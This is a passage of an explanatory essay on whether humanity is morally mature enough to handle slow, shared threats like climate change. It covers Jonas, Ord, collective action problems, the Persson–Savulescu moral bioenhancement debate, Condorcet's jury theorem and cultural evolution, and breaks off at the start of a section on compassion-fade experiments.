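# Moral maturity and humanity's response to long-term shared threats: the arguments and the historical record

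## What it would mean for humanity to be morally immature

Several philosophers think that human beings, taken together, are not, or not yet, morally good enough to deal with dangers that build up slowly and mostly harm strangers or people not yet born. They argue that human power has grown until one careless generation can damage the whole planet, while human morality still works best in small communities. Others reply that people care enough about distant harm, and that the trouble lies in rules that reward the selfish, industries that the remedy would hurt, or the cost of the remedy itself. The dispute is about ethics, but much of the evidence comes from history, because people have faced such dangers before and have sometimes dealt with them.

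Moral maturity is the degree to which a person, a society or humanity as a whole is disposed to see what is right, care about it and act on it, even when that requires sacrifice. The hardest tests of it are problems like climate change, where the harm builds slowly, many parties together cause it or could prevent it, and it falls largely on people far away or in the future.

### An ethics of the near

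The worry is older than the climate debate. The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas gave it its best-known form in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), which Theis (2019), in *Hans Jonas' Ethik der Verantwortung*, called epoch-making on its fortieth anniversary. Jonas had already published the core of the argument in *Technology and Responsibility* (1973), where he wrote that all earlier ethics took for granted that human action does not reach far. The chorus in Sophocles's *Antigone* marvels at the creature who ploughs the earth and nets the sea, yet both come through unharmed. Nature therefore needed no moral protection, and right and wrong concerned people dealing with people close by. Jonas observes that in each of the famous maxims, from loving one's neighbour to Kant's ban on treating others merely as means, the agent and the other person are alive at the same time.

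Modern technology ended that arrangement. Its effects spread across the globe, accumulate and often cannot be undone, so each generation acts in conditions its predecessors have altered. Jonas thought the old rules still held between neighbours but gave no guidance on such effects. Kant's test, for example, asks whether a person could will, without contradiction, that everyone act on the same principle. People now alive could will their own happiness even if it meant misery for their descendants, or no descendants at all, and their principle would pass the test because it contains no contradiction. Jonas therefore proposed a further rule, "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth", and addressed it to governments more than to private persons. He added that "the non-existent has no lobby", so governments, which answer to interests that exist now,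 were badly placed to obey the rule.

He remarks that fear can take the place of virtue when a danger is near enough to hit the people who cause it, but that it fails when the danger is remote. If that is right, the historical successes should mostly involve threats that the people in charge expected to suffer themselves.

His claim about *all* earlier ethics is less well supported, because the evidence for it comes from scripture, Greek drama and a handful of great philosophers. Such books seldom recorded the customs by which villagers rationed pasture or irrigation water, and those customs may well have taken account of a more distant future than Kant's ethics did.

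### The adolescent species

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies threats to human survival, compares humanity to an adolescent. Ord (2020) points out in *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves* that a typical species lasts about a million years and *Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old. On the scale of a single life, a four-year election cycle takes up about four hours, and a visionary who thinks three elections ahead is planning for half a day. Ord calls the traits humanity shows at this scale civilizational virtues and vices, and he thinks humanity has too little patience and prudence. In his view, humanity's whole future has been at stake since the invention of nuclear weapons in 1945. He estimates that humanity had something like a one in a hundred chance of destroying its future in the last century, and has a one in six chance of doing so in this one. These figures are his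 own judgement, and he says that nobody can measure such risks precisely.

In a second essay, *Why it's time for a new ethical perspective on humanity*, Ord grants that humanity is not a coherent agent, but argues that companies and countries are not fully coherent either, yet people speak of their interests without confusion. This is only half convincing, because a company has a board that can make decisions and staff who can be told to carry them out, and humanity has neither. Adolescents also grow up on a biological timetable, under adult supervision, and learn from mistakes that rarely kill them. Ord himself says that humanity has no guardian and that nobody learns from extinction. Comparing humanity to an adolescent captures its recklessness well, but gives no reason to expect that it will grow up.

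The charge of immaturity can also mean at least three things, and each of them calls for a different remedy.

Moral immaturity may mean that individuals lack the right motives. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu hold roughly this view, arguing that evolution fitted human moral psychology to life in small groups. If they are right, better treaties will not help much until people's motives change.

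Humanity's motives may instead be adequate and its institutions at fault. As Ord notes, most of the people a government's decisions will affect do not exist yet, so they have no vote. Wales has gone a small way towards fixing this by appointing a commissioner for future generations, who can question the government on their behalf.

Alternatively, morality may be improving, but too slowly. Ord takes this point from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who thought that humanity had become powerful faster than it had become wise. Ord's examples show that moral change does happen. Until the 1960s, most people in the West did not consider environmental damage a moral matter, but within a few decades many were treating recycling as a mark of decency. Such a large change within a lifetime is fast for ethics, but it may still be slow compared with changes in weapons and biotechnology.

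### Whether a civilization can have virtues

The philosopher Anders Sandberg asked what would have to be true for talk of humanity's character to be more than a loose metaphor. In *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks* (2025), he sets out two accounts of how a group can have a virtue. On the summative account, a group is honest or brave when most of its members are. Plato's wise city similarly gets its wisdom from its rulers. On the other account, a virtue can arise from the way a group is organised. In science, for example, individual researchers are biased and make mistakes, but scientific institutions weed out many of the errors, so the community as a whole can be more truthful than its members.

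If the summative account is complete, humanity can mature only by producing better people. If structure also matters, better rules could make a civilization more responsible without changing its people, and bad rules could make a civilization of decent people reckless. Sandberg notes that nobody really wants climate change and that no individual could cause it.

Good results do not settle whether humanity is morally mature, though. Sandberg gives the example of a market, in which self-interested trade can bring about general prosperity that no trader intended. The market counts as virtuous if a group only has to reliably behave virtuously, but not if, as the philosopher Miranda Fricker holds, its members must together commit themselves to the good end because it is good. The same question applies to any treaty that countries sign for their own benefit, which would show that humanity can cope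 but reveal little about its character.

An opposing objection is that the behaviour of large populations follows its own laws, as the pressure of a gas does, and so deserves neither praise nor blame. Sandberg answers that small events in human affairs sometimes have large effects, as when one conference at Bretton Woods in 1944 founded the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. He cautiously concludes that humanity has some collective agency but, in a world of sovereign states, too little control over its joint actions to count as fully autonomous. This description makes humanity more like a crowd than an adolescent.

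### Ten countries

Groups can fail in a well-understood way even when their members have no motive worse than ordinary self-interest. Suppose ten countries share a polluted sea. Each can pay 1 to clean part of it, and each payment brings every country, including the payer, a benefit worth 0.3, for a total of 3. A country that pays alone loses 0.7. If all ten pay, each gains 2, but if only nine pay, the tenth gains 2.7. Whatever the others do, a country is better off by 0.7 if it doesn't pay. If all ten governments reason this way, the sea stays dirty and no country gains anything.

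Social scientists call this a collective action problem, in which everyone gains if everyone contributes, but each party does better by leaving the effort to others. Enjoying the clean sea without paying is free riding. The philosopher Garrett Cullity, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* (2025), gives three conditions for the problem: each party's benefit depends mainly on what the others contribute, its own contribution costs it more than it gets back, and its choice has little effect on theirs. The last condition is the one diplomats can work on. If one country's payment reliably brought in three more, the four payments would return 1.2 to each country, and the first payer would come out 0.2 ahead.

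The best-known version is the shared pasture in Hardin (1968), *The Tragedy of the Commons*, the example that made the phrase famous. Each herdsman considers adding one more animal. The owner keeps the whole gain from the animal, while all the herdsmen share the damage from overgrazing, so each keeps adding animals until the pasture fails. Garrett Hardin, an ecologist, concluded that "Freedom in a commons brings ruin to all." Years later, in *The Tragedy of the Commons* on the economics reference site Econlib, he wrote more narrowly that an *unmanaged* commons ends in ruin. This was a large concession because it leaves open whether the users of a pasture can manage it themselves.

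The problem is worse between generations than between the ten countries. If the countries were instead ten generations, each able to pay 1 for the benefit of those that follow, the first would get nothing back from the rest, even if they all paid in turn. It would therefore have no self-interested reason to want even a universal agreement, whereas each of the ten countries does. Drawing on the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry concludes that climate change, seen as a matter between generations of individuals, is not a collective action problem but "worse than that".

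Between the village pasture and the global climate lies a range of difficulty, and Jagers, Harring and colleagues (2019), in *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action*, tried to say what moves a problem along it. They name four features:

- Many actors. People become anonymous to one another, each contribution looks negligible, and representatives with interests of their own do the bargaining.
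- Distance in space. The parties differ more in wealth, power and culture, and trust each other less.
- Distance in time. Nobody can return a favour to the dead or punish them, so the give-and-take that keeps small groups honest has nothing to work on.
- Complexity. A fisherman can see that a bay is running out of fish, but it takes a large scientific effort to establish that the atmosphere is overloaded.

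Problems combine these four features differently. Plastic in the sea involves a huge number of actors but is fairly simple and becomes visible quickly, while climate change scores high on all four. Jagers and colleagues therefore expect even very strong environmental values to change behaviour little on their own, except in unusual conditions. They argue that large problems need a third party, such as a state, that can monitor, reward and punish. They admit that setting up the third party is itself a collective action problem, and that there is no world government to do the job among countries. Their paper offers a framework but does not test it, and they note that most of the evidence behind such theories comes from small experiments and single cases.

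### Four explanations and eight cases

A long-term problem that goes unsolved therefore has four possible explanations, each of which corresponds to changing one number in the ten-country example.

The motive explanation is that people care too little. Suppose each government gave some weight, relative to its own benefit, to the benefit its payment brings the other nine, which totals 2.7. On these numbers, any weight above about 0.26, or roughly a quarter, would lead a government to pay even if no other did.

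According to the incentive explanation, countries fail to cooperate because the rules reward free riding. If any country that stays out is fined more than 0.7, all ten will contribute, even if their governments are as selfish as before.

The distribution explanation is that identifiable losers block action. Suppose the clean-up costs one country 4 instead of 1, because its main industry does the polluting. Even with full cooperation it receives 3 and ends up 1 worse off, so it will resist any agreement that does not compensate it. The same can happen inside a country whose citizens gain on average while one region or trade is ruined. Aklin and Mildenberger (2018), in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, make this case for climate policy and find the evidence for the free-riding account weak relative to its influence. Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023) responded in the same journal with *Comment*.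 Part of that exchange concerns what the free-riding theory predicts, for instance whether countries should match one another's efforts. In the ten-country example they should not, since each does best by staying out whatever the others do, so a lack of matching in the real world would not count against the theory in this simple form.

The cost explanation is that the remedy is too expensive or does not exist. If each payment cost a country 0.2 instead of 1, every country would clean up out of self-interest, without a treaty or a change in attitude.

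More than one of these can be true at once, and they interact because a cheaper remedy takes less virtue. Eight historical cases provide some test of which ones mattered in each case. They are the management of shared land and water before the modern state, Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade, the eradication of smallpox, the protection of the ozone layer, flood defence and disaster preparation, nuclear weapons since 1945, aid and vaccines for people far away, and climate change.

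These eight cases are not a random sample, which limits what they can prove. One clear success is enough to refute the claim that humanity *cannot* solve problems of a given kind, though only for that kind, and no number of chosen successes gives a success rate. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes (1990) retested the arguments of three admired studies in comparative politics on cases chosen without regard to outcome, and each time the conclusions changed. It helps that the eight include failures as well as successes, but they are all famous, so the many obscure agreements that achieved nothing are missing. Wider surveys are less encouraging. Research by Hoffman and colleagues, cited in *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access*, found that treaties outside trade and finance have often fallen short of their aims,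 and that enforcement provisions were the main thing that could improve them.

The historical record has another gap that choosing different cases could not fill. It includes only disasters that people survived to write about, so it provides little direct evidence about the kind Ord fears most.

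## The argument that evolved psychology is unfit for global threats, and its critics

Ingmar Persson of the University of Gothenburg and Julian Savulescu of Oxford have made the fullest case that the problem is human motives, which evolution shaped for life in small groups. In *Unfit for the future*, a summary of their book of the same name, Savulescu and Persson (2012) conclude that humanity needs moral enhancement, a deliberate strengthening of the motivation to do right. They expect education to provide some of this. Because moral education has had only modest success since Confucius and Socrates, they also want research into moral bioenhancement, the use of drugs, genetics or brain devices for the same purpose.

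### Small groups with large powers

The argument starts from the claim that harming people is easier than benefiting them. Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, point out that almost any driver could kill several people today by steering into a crowd, while most drivers will never have the chance to save as many. To save them, a driver would have to come across people in danger and have the means to remove the danger. Persson and Savulescu compare a life to a house of cards, which falls if someone removes one card but stands only if nearly all of them stay in place. Killing a person therefore takes away her whole future, whereas saving her once supplies only one of the countless things she needs to have it.

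In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011), the philosopher John Harris called it absurd to claim that harming people is easier than benefiting them. He argued that a vaccine that ends a disease for good probably saves at least as many people as the disease used to kill. Persson and Savulescu replied that smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century, and that the programme that ended it took ten years and had to reach every country, while spreading the disease again would take far less time and knowledge. They accept that an ordinary donor in a rich country could save some 1,350 lives over a lifetime, but only because the world is so unequal and other people have already built the aid agencies. They seem to be right that one person can do more harm than good in a day. It doesn't follow that harm exceeds benefit over a century, since far more people want to help one another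 than to kill, and vaccines, laws and agencies outlast the people who made them.

Technology increases people's power to do both good and harm, but the harm they can do is now greater. A superpower could use its nuclear weapons to make worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever, which Persson and Savulescu call Ultimate Harm. Nobody could do an equal amount of good, because nobody can guarantee that worthwhile life will continue forever. Persson and Savulescu expect biological weapons, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence and cyberterrorism to give many more people the means to cause Ultimate Harm during this century. They speculate that technical progress since the middle of the last century has been for the worse overall, and will remain so as long as people cannot handle such means responsibly.

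This part of the argument concerns a few malicious or reckless people, which makes it a poor fit for climate change. *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement*, a later contribution to the debate, lists threats that include weapons built to destroy, but also climate change and antibiotic resistance, which persist because people are too apathetic to change their habits. An enhancement programme meant to prevent malicious attacks would have to reach almost everyone, since one person it missed could be enough to cause disaster, whereas a moderate improvement in many people might be enough to overcome apathy. For long-term problems, the argument therefore depends mainly on its account of ordinary psychology.

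According to Savulescu and Persson, human morality took shape in groups of no more than about 150 people, who could do serious harm to each other but not much good. People in such groups needed strong rules against injuring a neighbour and could manage without a general duty to help. From this the two philosophers derive several traits:

- People feel responsible for what they cause, and much less for what they fail to prevent.
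- They show a bias towards the near future, giving less weight to later events merely because they are later.
- They show parochial altruism, making sacrifices for their own group while mistrusting outsiders and playing down their misfortunes. Some experiments also find that sympathy fades as the number of victims rises.
- They feel little guilt for a harm that thousands cause together, because nobody can trace any part of it to them.

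They also cite loss aversion, the tendency to fear a loss more than one values an equal gain. It could discourage or encourage action against a threat, because a family that gives up its car suffers a loss, and so does a family whose house floods.

The four listed traits fit climate change well, but how far evolution has fixed them is a separate question. Persson and Savulescu cite an estimate by the psychologist Steven Pinker that the wars of the twentieth century would have killed two billion people, instead of 100 million, if they had been proportionally as deadly as those of a typical tribal society. Scholars dispute the tribal death rates behind such comparisons, but if the estimate is even roughly right, violence fell about twentyfold with no change in human biology. Persson and Savulescu reply that fewer outbreaks of violence are little comfort when a single one could kill everybody.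 This reply addresses optimism about war, but human psychology evidently still permits very different behaviour in different circumstances.

Savulescu and Persson model climate politics on Hardin's overgrazed pasture, but in their version a herdsman has good reason to keep fewer cattle if he can trust enough of the others to do the same. The ten countries sharing a polluted sea faced a harder problem, because each did best by not paying even when all the others paid. If lack of trust is the obstacle, herdsmen need only more confidence in one another, which honest monitoring can give them without making them any kinder. Stronger altruism is needed only if, as Savulescu and Persson also say, people are prone to free ride.

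Since few people will make the sacrifice voluntarily, governments would have to impose it by law. The two philosophers expect elected governments not to do so, because a politician who proposed tough enough measures would be unlikely to win a second term. "Democracy is likely to fail," they wrote, a forecast that can be checked against climate policy since 2012. In a doctoral thesis in political science, MacKenzie (2013) challenged the usual reasons for such pessimism, such as short electoral cycles and impatient voters, and argued that democracy can encourage longer-term thinking.

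### Fifty-one per cent

Optimists about democracy sometimes appeal to a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. Suppose voters choose between two options, one of which is correct, and each voter independently has the same chance, above one half, of picking it. The majority is then more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the electorate grows. Savulescu and Persson argue that, by the same reasoning, if the bias towards the near future and parochial altruism make voters slightly more likely to be wrong than right about the climate, a large electorate is almost certain to choose the wrong policy.

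The arithmetic is correct. With 1,001 voters who are each right 51% of the time, the expected number of correct votes is about 510, which is ten more than half. Chance typically moves the total by about 16 votes either way, so a lead of ten survives roughly three times in four. With 10,001 voters the expected lead is about 100 votes, and chance typically moves the total by only 50. The lead grows in step with the electorate, but the scatter grows only with its square root. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, calculated the majority's chance for electorates of up to 1,001, and the same method extends their figures to larger ones:

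| Number of voters | Majority right, if each voter is right 51% of the time | Majority right, if each voter is right 49% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 53% | 47% |
| 101 | 58% | 42% |
| 1,001 | 74% | 26% |
| 10,001 | 98% | 2% |

A difference of two percentage points in the average voter's chance of being right can turn near-certain success into near-certain failure, and nobody knows whether real voters are right more or less than half the time. Goodin and Estlund (2004), in *The persuasiveness of democratic majorities*, call this the sting in the theorem's tail and doubt that anyone can settle the question directly. Citizens know little about public affairs, but it is hard to see how ignorance alone could make them do worse than a coin toss.

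The calculation also assumes that voters make their mistakes independently. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2010) describe this assumption as "notoriously violated". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that secret voting does not make votes independent, because voters who never speak to each other still read the same news, share the same concepts and fall for the same misleading evidence. If voters err because they inherit the same evolved biases, as Savulescu and Persson argue, that is also a reason to think they err together.

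Suppose, with invented numbers, that voters face ten climate decisions. On four of them the common evidence and habits of mind help, so each voter has a 60% chance of being right. On the other six they mislead, so each voter has a 40% chance. The average voter is right 48% of the time, and if mistakes were independent, a large electorate at that rate would almost never choose well. Because voters share evidence and habits of mind, the electorate instead gets nearly all of the four decisions right and nearly all of the six wrong, so it succeeds about 40% of the time. A large crowd does about as well as the evidence and assumptions its members share, which is why Dietrich and Spiekermann think deliberation and education matter much more than Condorcet's version suggests.

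A pessimist could still insist that voters are always biased towards the near future, so all ten decisions belong with the six. But that claim does not rely on the theorem, and one electorate that accepted a sacrifice for later generations would count against it.

Another difficulty is that Condorcet's theorem assumes voters are all trying to answer the same factual question. Someone who understands climate change but votes for cheap petrol has not made a factual mistake, because he was voting for what suits him. Savulescu and Persson mainly argue that people care too little, and a theorem about judgement has little bearing on that problem. Goodin and Estlund suggest how an observer might spot self-interested voting. If an electorate that is 90% white and 10% black splits 90 to 10 on a racial question, the most likely explanation is that people voted according to their race. On a choice between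 present comfort and the welfare of people not yet born, every voter belongs to the group that would have to give something up.

### A cure designed by the patients

Persson and Savulescu most want to strengthen two moral dispositions, altruism and a sense of justice. They think both have a biological basis, citing similarities between identical twins and the greater empathy that some psychologists find in women. They suggest that biomedical methods might make men in general more like the men whose empathy and aggression are closer to women's. An average difference between the sexes may owe much to upbringing, so this is weak evidence for a drug target. Persson and Savulescu also admit that nobody has found a treatment with precise enough effects. Andersson reviews the candidates in their book in *Moral Enhancement Won't Work*, a critique he wrote as a master's student at Gothenburg. The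 hormone oxytocin may raise trust, but trust is not obviously what climate policy lacks. Some antidepressants alter people's response to unfair offers, but it is hard to tell whether they affect the sense of justice or only temper. More recently, the search has turned to psychedelic drugs. *Psychedelics as moral bioenhancers*, the plan for a review of the ethical arguments about them, records an older and more basic objection, that people disagree about what would count as a moral improvement.

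Harris's first objection of principle is that moral enhancement must largely consist of improving people's understanding. Persson and Savulescu reply that people often know what is right and fail to do it, as Harris himself says, and that a cleverer person can have just as weak a will. His second objection is that people who could no longer do wrong would have lost their freedom. They reply that if choices can be free even though causes fully determine them, a treatment that makes people choose well more often leaves them as free as a naturally virtuous person. If freedom requires that causes do not fully determine choices, no treatment could be fully effective, and the freedom survives. This seems to settle whether an enhanced person acts freely, but not who may decide to enhance her. In a 2008 paper, Persson and Savulescu held that safe moral enhancement should be compulsory, though Coyne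 (2018) notes in *An Unfit Future* that they had apparently dropped this requirement by the time of the book.

Andersson's own objection has become known as the bootstrapping problem. If people are morally deficient, so are those who will design, regulate and administer the treatment. But if some people are good enough to do this well, the premise that humanity is unfit looks doubtful. Savulescu and Persson concede that people as they are now would have to apply the techniques and that this is risky, but they think the situation is desperate enough to justify the research.

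A better reply to Andersson, from other readers, was that the argument requires people to be fallible, not bad. People who judge well most of the time can build safeguards against their rare but disastrous lapses, as drivers who sometimes speed can vote for speed limits and a smoker who wants to stop can buy nicotine patches. Moral education is also taught by imperfect adults, yet few people conclude that it is pointless. Andersson accepted the parallel but thought bioenhancement riskier, partly because a student can stop listening to a lecture. The objection refutes the view that people are thoroughly corrupt, but it is only a warning to those who hold the milder view that people's good motives run out too early.

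The exchange also raised a more awkward question about which traits a treatment would strengthen. One reader imagined it spreading without compulsion, because hospitals, banks and police forces would prefer to hire people who had taken it. Another pointed out that employers pay for loyalty to the firm and governments may want patriots. Such a market could easily produce more parochial altruism, the trait that worries Persson and Savulescu. Even a stronger sense of justice might not help governments agree. Indian officials have tended to see climate change as a question of justice between former colonies and the countries that grew rich first, while American officials have seen it as a question of pollution. If both sides felt more strongly about justice, compromise might become harder.

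A deeper objection is that the argument defeats itself. A safe treatment might give citizens just enough concern for foreigners to make their government pay for the clean-up whatever the others did. The first of the ten countries to adopt it would pay more than it got back, and its nine untreated neighbours would benefit for nothing. A government that cared only about its own people would therefore want every other country to take the treatment but would decline it at home. The treatment, like the clean-up, contributes to a common good and so invites free riding. If the ten governments could impose it on everyone, they could presumably have agreed to clean the sea instead.

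The best answer is that a treatment might be easier to enforce than a clean-up. Inspectors have to measure pollution every year, but one dose might last a lifetime, and a state would need to check it only once. This could be an advantage inside a country with working courts, though it reintroduces compulsion. Among sovereign states, nobody is in a position to compel anyone. Drawing on Jonas, Coyne grants for the sake of argument that moral bioenhancement would work, but adds that the ecological crisis is more complex than badly motivated people misusing a tool. The same is true of nuclear weapons, since the likelihood that anyone uses them depends on the military systems around them.

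### A switch that harsh conditions throw

The premise about evolution has its own critics. In *Butchering Benevolence*, Sauer (2019) uses the term "evolutionary conservatism" for the view that inherited psychology tightly limits how inclusive morality can become. On this view, natural selection favoured people who helped relatives and those likely to return the favour over people who spent effort on anyone else. A morality that gives standing to people, and sometimes animals, whether or not they can help or harm one's own group should therefore be unstable, if it arises at all.

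The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell reply in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018) that such a morality does exist. Many people now believe that they owe something to the severely disabled, to animals and to future generations, none of whom can repay them. Buchanan and Powell call this the inclusiveness anomaly, because standard evolutionary accounts do not predict it.

*The Evolution of Moral Progress* proposes that people's moral concern for outsiders varies with conditions rather than having fixed limits. Water fleas grow armour when they detect signs of predators and do without it otherwise. Similarly, on this model, people become hostile to outsiders when they meet signs that once went with danger from other groups: attack, exploitation, competition for food and infectious disease. Brownstein and Kelly (2019), in their review of the book, call this the adaptive plasticity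 model, because the same inherited mind produces different moralities in different surroundings. The philosopher Allan Gibbard stresses in his own review that, because the response depends on how harsh life seems, a demagogue can shrink people's moral concern by persuading them that times are hard. On Gibbard's rough reading of the evolutionary story, good times offered gains from trade, marriage and alliance with other groups, so genes that let people relax their hostility in good times could spread.

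On this account, mild conditions permit moral progress but do not by themselves cause it. Buchanan and Powell also rely on what they call open-ended normativity, the ability to state the rules one follows, criticise them and change one's behaviour accordingly. They think it helped drive the abolition of slavery and the human rights movement. Gibbard finds this plausible but notes that nobody has explained why reflection should lead towards inclusion more often than away from it. Brownstein and Kelly object that the prosperous, large-scale societies in which inclusive values have spread may also have weakened families and local communities, so moral gains in one area can come with losses in another.

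The anomaly is good evidence against the claim that evolved psychology makes concern for strangers impossible. It is weaker evidence about long-term problems, because moral maturity includes making sacrifices, and a country can recognise the rights of animals or future people in its laws while giving up very little for them. If the switch works as the theory describes, delay in dealing with slow dangers also reduces people's willingness to cooperate, in addition to harming the climate. A society that waits until drought and crop failure arrive will face them under the conditions that make people least generous to outsiders.

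Persson and Savulescu replied that they could accept Buchanan and Powell's explanation as far as it went, but that it did not reach its goal. Buchanan and Powell themselves hold that altruism is essentially parochial, and Persson and Savulescu argued that this rules out a morality as fully inclusive as the one Buchanan and Powell intend. The point has some force, because people who have stopped fearing foreigners may still be indifferent to them and unwilling to sacrifice much for them. Persson and Savulescu also denied that they had ever treated moral attitudes as hard-wired, and said they thought those attitudes more open to the influence of reasoning and culture than Buchanan and Powell did. This is notable because the more culture can change moral attitudes, the less urgent it is to change human biology.

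### Working around psychology

Sauer agrees that people extend their concern to others only when they are safe and prosperous, but draws the opposite conclusion. On this view, people will fail to extend their concern in the poor and violent societies where persecution is worst, so the conservatives are right about the cases that matter most. Sauer adds that hoping for better attitudes as a way out is circular, because those attitudes require the peace and prosperity they are supposed to produce.

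This objection is strong for ethnic conflict but weaker for climate change. By Savulescu and Persson's own account, rich countries are responsible for the greatest emissions, and the objection implies that people living in such favorable conditions should be generous. If safe and wealthy electorates still decline to act for distant people, harsh conditions cannot be the explanation.

One of Sauer's two proposals for getting around the limits of empathy is to change what disgusts or shames people, since these feelings are strong and seem to attach to almost anything. Shame sustained foot-binding in China and duelling in Europe for centuries. Both collapsed within about a generation once people became ashamed of different things, and people didn't have to become more empathetic first. The recent history of recycling suggests that this can work for the environment too, though a visible offence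 disgusts people more easily than an invisible gas does.

Sauer's other proposal is to build institutions that get good results from people as they are. He compares morality with knowledge. Human brains have hardly changed in 10,000 years, yet people have flown to the moon, because libraries, schools and scientific communities do what no single brain can. Similarly, markets let millions of strangers work together to make a pen without needing to care about the person who will write with it. Elections give politicians who want power a reason to follow the wishes of a majority. Sauer borrows from the philosopher Joseph Heath the idea that such arrangements economise on moral motivation, so that a society gets more cooperation from its limited goodwill. Kinder attitudes may then follow. In laboratory bargaining games, people from market societies tend to make the fairest offers to strangers.

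The examples share a weakness when the beneficiaries live far in the future. People not yet born can neither buy nor vote, so there is no obvious reason why an institution that runs entirely on the self-interest of the living would serve them. Someone alive has to want it to, so some moral motivation is still needed. Much less may be needed, however, because it is easier to persuade people to support a carbon tax once than to persuade them to think of their great-grandchildren every time they drive.

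### One Earth

In *Characteristic processes of human evolution caused the Anthropocene*, Waring, Wood and Szathmáry (2024) argue that neither kinder people nor clever rules will be enough if human groups have to compete. In cultural evolution, groups with more successful practices grow, and other groups copy them or give way to them. By their account, the most successful practices over the long run have been those that let a group take more from its surroundings, beginning with cooperative hunting and later including irrigation and fossil fuels. Each gain made the group bigger, and the bigger group then took more. They estimate that human groups have grown by a factor of about a hundred million through this process.

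People develop the means to exploit a resource before they agree on rules to limit its use. They built whaling ships first and agreed on whaling limits once whales grew scarce. Such rules tend to become strong only at the scale of a society that can enforce them, which is why fines for pollution are common within nations and rare between them. Waring and colleagues think that competition between groups helped produce these rules. Among lobster fishers in Maine, for example, rivalry between harbour gangs seems to have strengthened cooperation inside each gang.

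The same process cannot easily produce rules for the whole planet. Selection needs a population of competitors that differ in how well they do. Villages that manage their water well can outlast villages that do not. For global rules, the competitors would have to be whole planets, each with its own world society, and there is only one. The groups that do exist compete on a shared Earth, where a group that uses less leaves more for its rivals. Waring and colleagues sketch two futures. In the bleaker one, countries compete ever more directly over resources and the most aggressive groups prosper. In the other, countries build global rules through voluntary cooperation, despite evolutionary pressure against it.

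In the ten-country example, a country that pays always finishes 1 behind a country that does not, however many pay. At the lower price of 0.2, every country that simply wants to be better off will pay. But each payment also gives 0.3 to every rival, so the payer still falls 0.2 behind those that do not pay. If countries prosper or fail according to their standing relative to one another, they may not use even a remedy that leaves each payer better off.

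It is uncertain how strongly countries compete in this way. Waring and colleagues report that emissions per person rise with a country's score on the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy, and that among large companies, those with more revenue emit more. These links between success and emissions do not show that groups spread because they emit, and rich countries can look for other sources of energy. Waring and colleagues expect selection to work much faster on the world's roughly 300 million companies, which last less than 20 years on average, than on its roughly 200 nations.

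Waring and colleagues also acknowledge the counterevidence. Global agreements do exist, such as the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and solving climate change takes far less cooperation than merging humanity into a single society. Their models also leave out foresight, which is how people usually make treaties. Negotiators do not need a rival planet to learn from if they can copy what worked in an earlier treaty, or watch one country try a tax before others adopt it. The theory therefore shows that blind selection is unlikely to produce global rules, but it does not rule out designing them deliberately. Waring and colleagues themselves recommend policies designed to reward restraint, such as carbon taxes and tariffs, and clubs of countries that act together.

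### Telling the positions apart

All of these accounts predict that countries will be slow to act on climate change, so slow action alone doesn't support one over the others. The useful evidence comes from cases where one supposed cause changed while the others stayed much the same.

Persson and Savulescu say that moral enhancement is necessary, which makes their claim easy to test. The claim is false, at least for similar problems, if people have solved a long-term problem through real sacrifice without first coming to care more about outsiders. A solution that required little sacrifice would not refute them, because they never denied that people will do good when it requires no sacrifice. Their claim would gain support if people who knew the facts, trusted others to contribute, and lived under rules that punish free riding still voted to repeal those rules as soon as they had to make sacrifices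 themselves.

If Buchanan and Powell are right, concern for outsiders should rise and fall within the same population, too quickly for genetic change to explain. It should shrink after a recession, an epidemic or a campaign of fear, even one that exaggerates the danger. This is hard to test because safety usually comes with wealth, schools and courts, any of which might be the real cause of greater concern for outsiders. The cleanest tests would use sudden shocks, or false alarms that changed only what people believed.

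The order of events matters for Sauer's view. If rules came first and kinder attitudes followed, institutions probably produced the cooperation, whereas if a moral campaign forced the rules through, people's motives probably did. It matters just as much what happens when a rule lapses, since cooperation that collapses at once owed little to anyone's character. Brownstein and Kelly caution that movements that look like overnight successes, such as British abolitionism, may have depended on norms and informal institutions that took far longer to build. A historian's choice of starting point can therefore determine which cause seems to come first.

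Waring and colleagues call for models that test whether global cooperation can evolve on a single planet, and for measurements of how strongly selection acts on nations and companies. The historical record allows a more direct check. If rivalry between groups is the main obstacle to cooperation, governments should sometimes reject a remedy that would benefit their own country because it would benefit a competitor more. If governments nearly always adopt such remedies once they are cheap enough, the obstacle was cost rather than rivalry.

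## Experiments on concern for distant and future people

Experimenters can change one cause while holding the others fixed, which seldom happens in history. They can ask for money for one child or for eight, or let people take freely from a common pool and then have them vote on its use. In many of these experiments people give up real money, whereas surveys that ask what people would pay for climate action record only intentions. The results bear on three traits that Persson and Savulescu trace to evolution: sympathy that weakens as the number of victims grows, favouritism towards one's own group, and neglect of the future.

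### One child and eight

Compassion fade is psychologists' term for the decline in sympathy as the number of people in need grows. In *Compassion Fade* (2014), Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues paid 168 Swedish students 70 crowns each to fill in a survey, then invited them to give some of it to Save the Children. Some students read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl facing hunger, others about Moussa, a nine-year-old boy, and the rest about both. Students who saw one child gave 24.5 crowns on average, and those who saw two gave 21.5. This gap is small, and it is statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which ignores the possibility of an effect in the other direction. With hypothetical money the gap was wider, at 37.7 crowns for one child and 26.3 for two.

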